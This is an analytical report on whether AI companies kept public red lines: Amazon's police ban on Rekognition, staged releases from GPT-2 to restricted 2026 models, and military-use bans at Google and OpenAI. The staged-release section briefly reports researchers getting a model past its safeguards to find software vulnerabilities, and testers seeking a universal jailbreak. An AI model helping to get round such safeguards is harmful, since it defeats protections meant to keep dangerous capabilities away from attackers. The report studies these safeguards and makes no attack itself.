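# Red lines stated by AI companies and whether they held

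## What a red line is and how to judge whether it held

AI companies have made many public promises, including to release models in stages, keep them out of weapons, stay under the control of a nonprofit, let anyone download their models, and pause if safety measures fall behind. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and larger technology firms such as Google, Meta and Amazon. Most of the promises were voluntary, and some have changed a good deal since.

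A commitment is any public promise about future conduct. A red line is a developer's commitment not to do a certain thing, or to stop if a certain thing happens.

The term has a second, stricter use in diplomacy. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions that states agree on internationally and that hold "under any circumstances". An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, divides them into forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, and forbidden behaviours of the AI system itself, such as copying itself without approval. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. A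 company's red line has no treaty or inspectorate backing it, and it tends to concern the company's own decisions, such as whom to sell to or when to stop training a model.

Many statements that sound like red lines are forecasts, value statements or goals. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistent statements and broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, mixes several kinds. In one entry, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years. That is a forecast, which can be wrong but can't be broken. Another entry, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, is a value statement, which a company can hold while doing almost anything. The *Global Call* sets a goal of an international agreement by the end of 2026, and missing that date would be a failure but not a broken promise.

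The entry closest to a red line is that Anthropic will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities. ControlAI sets this against the company's boast that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model outperformed competitors. The entry does name an act that Anthropic could later commit, but the wording is ControlAI's summary, and we would need the original sentence to conclude that Anthropic breached it.

### Where the promise is written

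The same words bind more tightly in some documents than in others. The table runs roughly from the weakest hold to the strongest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | The speaker, at any time | Nobody; reporters can quote it back |
| Principles page | Management, by editing the page | Nobody directly; staff and customers can protest or leave |
| Usage policy (the developer's rules for its customers) | Management | The company, against its customers |
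| Safety framework | Management or the board, under the framework's own procedure | The company itself, and a regulator where a law requires compliance |
| Corporate charter | Directors and shareholders; sometimes a public authority must consent | Directors or shareholders in court; for a charity, usually a state attorney general |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Any party, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private plaintiffs |

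The order is only rough. A contract is strongly binding, but the two parties can agree to delete a clause without telling anyone. A usage policy lets the company cut off a customer but gives the public no claim if the company fails to enforce it. The weaker forms can still have legal consequences, at least in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice.

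Frontier safety frameworks matter most for the rest of this report. A framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it must apply if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. Only Cohere's had neither. All twelve allowed the company to revise its policy. A California law, SB 53, has since given frameworks some legal weight by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one.

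### Five questions to ask

1. What exactly did the company write? OpenAI's framework has "We do not deploy" for models above a stated risk level until safeguards are in place. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Both appear in METR's comparison, and only OpenAI's wording sets a limit that the company could overstep. The essay on the OECD site offers a useful exercise: find one case plainly inside the line and one plainly outside it, then see how much grey lies between.

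2. What triggers it? The trigger is the event that makes the commitment apply. A sale to a forbidden customer is easy to recognise. A capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, is harder, because someone has to measure the model and the someone is usually the developer. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and the coding company Magic lean on numerical benchmarks, which leave less room for argument afterwards. Some triggers may resist definition altogether. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one difficulty with a line against AI that improves itself was that ordinary AI work already involves a little of that.

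3. What does keeping it cost? Lost sales, a delayed release, or an angry government all count. A promise to refrain from something the company had no wish to do costs nothing and tells an observer almost nothing.

4. Who may amend it, and how? Some texts require board approval or public notice. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer loosen a limit if rivals do not observe a similar one. A principles page may have no procedure at all.

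5. Who checks? All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have a section on accountability, though METR itself describes these as intentions to set up oversight. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, expected verification of red lines to be "a nightmare".

### Outcomes, and the difference between amending and breaking

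Five verdicts cover what can happen to a commitment:

- Kept under test: the trigger occurred, compliance was costly, and the company complied.
- Untested: the trigger has not occurred, so compliance shows little.
- Revised: the company changed the text, and a narrower or different limit remains.
- Dropped: the company withdrew the limit or no longer follows it.
- Breached: the company acted against the text while the text was in force.

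A single commitment can have several outcomes over time. For example, a company may revise a limit one year and breach the revised version the next.

Most of the dispute is over whether a company revised its red line or breached it. Suppose two companies each promise to stop training if their models reach some level of ability. Company A deletes the promise a year before its models reach that level, and announces the change. Company B leaves the promise on its website and keeps training after its models pass the level. Company B has deceived everyone who relied on the promise, while Company A has given employees a chance to resign, customers a chance to leave, and legislators a chance to act before the danger arrives. If the promise came with an amendment procedure and Company A followed it, then Company A did what it said it would do. Companies also have a legitimate reason to leave room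 for change, since they wrote these limits for models that did not yet exist.

Some people see no moral difference, and they have a serious case. A company makes a promise in advance to bind itself later, when it will want to break the promise. If it may rewrite the limit whenever the trigger gets close, the limit restrains it only while it has little reason to cross, and the people the promise was meant to protect end up in the same position as under Company B. ControlAI lists shifting statements and broken promises together. By the diplomats' definition, a "non-negotiable" prohibition with an update clause was never a red line.

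How to judge an amendment to a red line depends largely on when and how the company made it. An amendment made long before the trigger, with reasons and public notice, is a fairly ordinary change of policy. If the company quietly changes the line in the week before a launch, that is hard to tell from a breach, even if the text permits it. It is still worth labeling amendments and breaches separately because they are different events, but the label alone doesn't show how much blame the company deserves.

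### A small example: Amazon and police face recognition

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells an image-analysis service called Rekognition. It can compare faces, so an investigator can search a collection of mugshots for the person in a surveillance picture. On 10 June 2020, amid nationwide protests over racial injustice, Amazon barred the police from using it for a year. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) reported that civil rights activists and researchers had worried that such software made more errors on women and people of colour.

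Amazon's two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" and named three organisations that could keep using the service to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Nobody outside the company could tell whether "police" included federal agencies. Amazon did not answer when asked, according to an Associated Press report that Courthouse News (2020) carried.

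The legal text came later and was narrower. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's service terms for its article *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The copy from 24 June 2020 has no moratorium, and those from 26 June onward have one that applies only to criminal investigations. Amazon gave shareholders the narrow version in its 2022 proxy statement, and AWS still had it in its terms of May 2026. Under those terms, the moratorium covers police departments' use of the "face comparison feature" in connection with criminal investigations and exempts searches for missing persons.

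A neighbouring clause in the same terms requires law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to publish a description of how they use face recognition, citing an FBI statement as a model. So AWS evidently expects some law enforcement agencies to keep using Rekognition for this work, and "police departments" seems to cover fewer agencies than most readers of the 2020 announcement would have assumed. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". That is defensible if the moratorium is judged by the June 2020 terms, but much less so if it is judged by the announcement.

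The trigger is a police department wanting to compare faces in a criminal investigation. Police were already doing this before Amazon's moratorium began in 2020. In 2019, a sheriff's office in Oregon had shown reporters how it matched a camera image against old mugshots. It is harder to judge how much the moratorium hurt Amazon. The company gave up one feature for one class of customer and went on selling everything else. Civil rights groups and its own employees had been pressing it to stop those sales, so the moratorium may well have saved the company more trouble than it caused.

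Only Amazon can change its ban on police use of its facial recognition software. On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the one-year ban was due to expire, the company extended it "until further notice", according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* adds that Amazon did not explain why. In a statement on the extension, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the threats were the same as a year before (ACLU (2021)). Amazon had originally imposed the ban to give Congress time to write rules, but Congress still had only proposals in September 2026. That month, lawmakers reintroduced a bill to require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery (2026)). The extended ban has no end date or condition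 for ending it, so Amazon could lift it at any time.

As for checking, outsiders have done what they could:

- In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found a Justice Department inventory listing an FBI project that used Rekognition to look for nudity, weapons and explosives. The entry did not mention faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether it had blocked the FBI from the face functions and got no direct answer.
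- A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that the UK's police database had run the technology against millions of mugshots. Amazon denies a breach. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* had not verified his documents and thought some of the claims too broad. It also noted that Amazon's first response had centred on the moratorium not being a legal obligation.
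- Shareholders have pressed too. A proposal that the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) published complained that nobody could tell whether the ban reached other government agencies; a similar one had won 40.69% of the vote in 2022. Bloomberg's *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS* (2025) describes a later resolution asking the board to look for mismatches between Amazon's standards and its sales.

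Even Amazon may be unable to see whether police are following its moratorium on Rekognition. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to use Rekognition on them. The moratorium covers police departments, so it does not apply to an army. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. If that is also true of police customers, the ban depends heavily on their honesty.

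The fairest verdict is "revised", because the commitment is narrower than Amazon announced but has lasted longer than announced and is still in force after six years. Nobody has established a breach. Calling it "kept under test" would require evidence that Amazon turned away police business it wanted, and the public evidence for that is thin.

### Which promises get noticed

The eight groups of promises below have dated public wording and enough later reporting to compare what companies did with what they wrote. Requiring later reporting skews the sample. Reporters wrote about Amazon's moratorium when it began, when it was about to lapse, and when someone suspected a violation, but a company keeping its promise for another month isn't news. ControlAI's list is the extreme case because it includes only promises that went wrong. The share of failures among well-known cases is therefore a poor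 estimate of the share among all promises, and probably too high. Starting from a complete set of documents, as METR did with the twelve frameworks, avoids this problem but shows only what companies wrote. Counting every untested promise as kept would be the opposite mistake, because it would make companies look more reliable than the evidence shows.

A company can keep a foolish red line or drop one for good reasons, so whether a line held doesn't show whether it was wise. Amazon's ban, for example, could hold for another decade without settling whether the police should have the technology. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* disagreed about red lines as a way to govern AI. One, who used to work at a leading AI company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another worried that a line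 drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late doesn't help when it is needed.

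## Staged release, from GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, to few users or in smaller versions first, while watching for harm. OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for a page or so. Anthropic returned to a form of it in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software most people use. Both the practice and the reasons for it changed a great deal in between.

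### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model often wrote a coherent continuation. OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good one, though, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In its 14 February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use such a system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), along with the training code and the dataset. It published a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size.

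OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
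| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; private access to the two larger models for research partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for organisations that want to share models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May OpenAI explained that it had decided on the second step by considering how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, what uses it had seen, and how soon others would build the same thing. It thought many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, so holding it back would have achieved little.

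OpenAI came closest to stating a red line in August 2019. It planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It never specified how bad the findings would have to be.

### What OpenAI found

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It conceded that it could not see every threat.

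Misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an early-access partner, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

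The Cornell result is the best evidence that staging helped, since it was directly relevant to the decision. But it came from private testing of the full model. Observing public use of the smaller versions produced only an absence of evidence, and those versions were weaker than the full model.

Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need to catch at least 99.9%. It published the detector anyway, knowing this would also help people evade it.

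By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own GPT-2. Among them, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, chose not to release a large version of its own, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with a news-writing model called GROVER. OpenAI wrote that month that nobody had yet published a full-size model, but within days two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so. By November, larger models than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI kept to its schedule only to give other developers a complete test case of staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, recommended leaving time between releases to study risks and benefits as models grow.

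### The critics of 2019

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academics' response as largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The criticism continued in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported doubts about the fanfare from Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had helped release GROVER in stages.

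Others objected that secrecy blocks research. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Outsiders can't check a result or study a model's biases without access to the model, and OpenAI's partnerships gave that access only to the few institutions it picked.

OpenAI had conceded the third objection on the first day, acknowledging that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. Its main defence was that AI developers would eventually need norms for publishing dangerous work, like those already in place in biotechnology and computer security, and that somebody should start practising. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, backed the decision on similar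 grounds.

The critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself. It did no visible harm, and outsiders copied it in about six months. The staged release can still be defended as practice for more dangerous models. That defence depends on whether developers behaved differently when they had such models to release, and for several years their record was mixed.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the shrinking test period

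GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gave customers access through a programming interface. Until November 2021, customers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI said it did not publish the model because the interface brought in money for research, few outsiders had the hardware to run GPT-3, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

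OpenAI combined staged access to GPT-3 with permanent closure of its weights, two policies that people often confuse. Under staged access, a developer lets more people use a model as the developer learns more. OpenAI did this for people who wanted to use GPT-3, but it never published the weights for those who wanted to download and study the model. (Shelving a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, is different from both.) A developer may have good safety reasons for closing a model permanently, but doing so also protects a product. The GPT-2 experiment does little to justify permanent closure, because it ended with OpenAI publishing the weights.

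In a staged release, a model's weights can leak before the developer means to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked after 12 days. The paper also says that serious research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, and in some cases years.

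With GPT-4, OpenAI moved the main stage of the release to before the public launch. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work in which more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous behaviour. This was still a form of staged release, because a small group had access first and OpenAI changed the model in response.

The testing period then shrank. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, when they had once had months. OpenAI said it had automated much of the work and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.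 That defence is plausible for a model that differs little from the last one, but less reassuring for a new kind of model, because one person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

None of this breached a commitment on testing time, because OpenAI had not set a minimum in its GPT-2 experiment. This was a weakness of the norm from the beginning. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months but did not say which future models should be handled with the same caution.

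### Claude Mythos

Three signers of the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which brought back restricted release in 2026.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, its first such review. In tests, without human help, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public and would instead limit access, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, explains that the skills defenders want would also speed up attacks if everyone had them.

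According to a footnote in the same document, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low. It could therefore have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its own rules, and it held the model back on a judgement made at the time.

Anthropic said it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available" but wanted eventually to offer models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison, a software developer who quotes the statement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, was not given access to the model but still thought the decision a reasonable trade-off, because he found the security risks credible.

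Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, by then a larger group. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and expected them to flag requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

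Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), pointed out how quickly Anthropic had moved from a model too disruptive for existing safeguards to a public version. Anthropic replied that the safeguards had changed. It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic alone decided that the safeguards were good enough, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

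On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, after researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of the episode. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The shutdown disrupted customers, but it showed that a developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, whereas nobody could recall GPT-2's weights once OpenAI had published them.

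### One model, two sets of permissions

Anthropic has kept the split since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic extended it to the next versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. The two models cost the same.

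For Fable users, the restriction applies to particular requests. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged security questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. A novelist or an accountant may never notice this, but a security engineer will, and can apply to have the safeguards adjusted.

The programmes also cover some of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest why. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of September, scored 61.7%. A restriction on one especially powerful model would have been out of date within months, so Anthropic now restricts hacking ability in any model that has it.

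Anthropic has steadily expanded access. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Glasswing, and later let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, as it explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic consults the US government but chooses who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, had suggested giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". It also warned that outside auditors might soften their findings for fear of losing early access. Nobody has set up such a board, and the concern about auditors applies to Glasswing partners as much as it did to OpenAI's.

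OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who had enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's, found the two alike (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). This is one user's account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's benchmark table, which lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" separately from OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra.

Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon, without a stated risk and a stated condition for wider access, is weak evidence that the company follows a staged release norm. Only selected users had access when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index on 28 October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. A company may limit a new model because it is dangerous, because it is unfinished or because there aren't enough chips to serve everyone, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. In June,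 Anthropic rolled Fable 5 out gradually to subscribers because it lacked capacity, separately from the model's safety restrictions.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

Staged release works only while nobody else offers the same abilities without restrictions. Open-weight models are the most important competing systems because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove the developer's safeguards.

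Estimates of the lead depend on what is being measured. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap at six to seven months in October. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to Mythos. Counting from April, it would put open-weight models at the level of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. This estimate is rough, because a gap measured across many models may not hold for one that was unusually far ahead.

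Anthropic took fifteen weeks to go from first internal use to a public version with safeguards, which is slightly more than three months but less than six. The lead was therefore probably long enough for the developer's own work.

Defenders need longer because they have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get everyone to install them. A browser maker with early access can do this in weeks, but a hospital running old equipment may not manage it in a year. Organisations that joined Glasswing later also had less of the head start left. A six-month lead therefore seems long enough to protect the most widely used software, but too short for much of the software on neglected machines.

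The lead can also be shorter than average. When Anthropic examined the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could also identify them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so there was no lead for those flaws. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress this, because it was arguing at the time that its model should go back on sale, but it named the models and others could repeat the test. Each additional customer is also a possible leak, and competitors can copy a model by training on its answers. Fable has classifiers to detect customers who harvest its answers for this purpose.

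OpenAI also had a lead of about six months with GPT-2, and several groups that caught up chose to wait before publishing their models. Anthropic can't count on that now, because developers of open-weight models compete by publishing them, and no agreement obliges these developers to wait.

### Did the norm hold?

OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 even after larger models had made the staging pointless as a precaution. The condition that could have stopped the release counts as untested, because the misuse OpenAI was looking for did not appear.

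The wider norm of staged release lapsed, though hardly any of it had been written down as a commitment that could be breached. Starting with GPT-3, OpenAI no longer published the weights, which had been the final stage. The practice of spending months on the earlier stages lasted until GPT-4 and then, if reports from 2024 and 2025 are right, gave way to launch schedules.

Staged release returned in 2026 as a different practice with a different justification. OpenAI had worried about fake news and spam, whose harms are diffuse and hard to trace to a model. Anthropic worried about biological weapons and attacks on particular software, and it already had a demonstration of such attacks. Deciding who should have early access is much easier when the danger is a flaw in a browser, because the browser's maker can fix it, whereas nobody could have protected the public from misleading news articles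 in the same way.

Anthropic kept to what it wrote in April. It held Mythos Preview back from general sale, at some cost in revenue, and released the successor only with new safeguards. But it had already built the model when it made that statement, so the episode does not show whether the company would honour a promise made years ahead. On 30 November it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will again judge for itself when they are good enough. Anthropic has not announced a final stage at which everyone gets the hacking abilities that Mythos users have and Fable users lack.

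## Bans on military use at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google, OpenAI and Meta have each published a ban on military uses of their AI. Google's covered weapons and some surveillance but allowed other military work, while OpenAI and Meta prohibited military use in general. Between January 2024 and February 2025, each company deleted its ban or made an exception to it. By May 2026, Google and OpenAI had agreed to put their models on the US military's classified networks.

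### Google's list of 2018

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes. This is Google's first known limit on military use. Neither company has published the wording, so outsiders can't tell what the condition covered or how long it applied.

Google's public promise came out of a staff revolt over its AI work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles on 7 June. Google had confirmed only days earlier that it would not renew the Maven contract, CBS News noted in *Google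 Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google therefore wrote the rule after it had already given up the disputed contract.

In the principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy":

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google allowed itself exceptions where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, along with anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
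- Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Whether the weapons item applied depended on a technology's purpose. It clearly covered software that guides a missile but not payroll software for a naval base. Maven was harder to classify, because labelling objects in drone footage injures nobody but may help someone decide what to hit. The surveillance item was even looser, because it let Google work on any surveillance that broke no accepted norm, and governments disagree about what the norms are.

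Google also named the military work it meant to continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" but also expressed a "willingness to adapt". It set no procedure for amending them and appointed nobody outside the company to check whether it followed them.

### Cloud contracts under the 2018 text

In October 2018, months after publishing the list, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. This is the closest thing to evidence that Google kept to the weapons item when a large contract was at stake, but it is ambiguous because Google also lacked some of the government certifications it needed and might have lost anyway.

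Google continued to take on other government work. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google maintained that the contract was not aimed at military work related to weapons or intelligence. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion in total.

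Neither contract clearly crossed Google's red line, because the main purpose of general computing for an army is not to injure people. But the line depended on purpose, and a cloud provider often knows little about what its customers run, as Amazon said of the Israeli military's use of Rekognition. Some Google staff thought the company was too close to the line, and in May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking it to end its contracts with militaries.

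### Google deletes the list

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In that post, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should together build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

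This is a reason to work with the armed forces of democracies, which the 2018 text already allowed. Because armies need weapons, it is also a reason to delete the weapons item, but a weaker one. It doesn't explain why Google should no longer rule out surveillance that violates international norms.

The privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to honour the old ones. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticised the change in more detail and compared what the old and new principles said about human rights. Google had promised not to build technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights principles. It now promised due diligence to "align with" those principles, along with "user goals" and social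 responsibility. The centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive but thought the company owed the public a justification and a list of the safeguards it would use instead.

Google's ban is listed as "dropped". Nobody has shown that Google built a weapon while the ban was in force, and its largest known steps into military AI came after it deleted the ban. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Google therefore changed its written policy before its conduct, as a company should if it no longer intends to keep a promise. It would deserve more credit if it had acknowledged the promise when deleting it.

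### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's ban was broader and clearer. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the page and removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new policy forbade customers from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions.

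Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the change was meant to create universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. In a later email, he added that the company wanted to pursue certain national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the change would provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

The DARPA explanation is much better. "Military and warfare" was already about as clear as a rule can be, and after OpenAI removed it, Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. But a company that wants to help the Pentagon find flaws in software has a decent reason to narrow a blanket ban that stands in the way. OpenAI could have kept the phrase and added an exception for defensive computer security, but it chose wording that left room for much broader military use.

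Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety, and that much of warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected OpenAI to support the systems around weapons while denying any involvement with the weapons themselves. She thought this distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems that direct it.

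Some practices had changed before OpenAI removed its ban on military use. In August 2023 it joined a DARPA contest to find and fix software flaws with AI. Custom versions of ChatGPT suggested that US military personnel were already using it for paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. None of this was combat, and customers, not OpenAI, chose to use ChatGPT for paperwork. Still, OpenAI seems to have been paying little attention to the ban before removing it.

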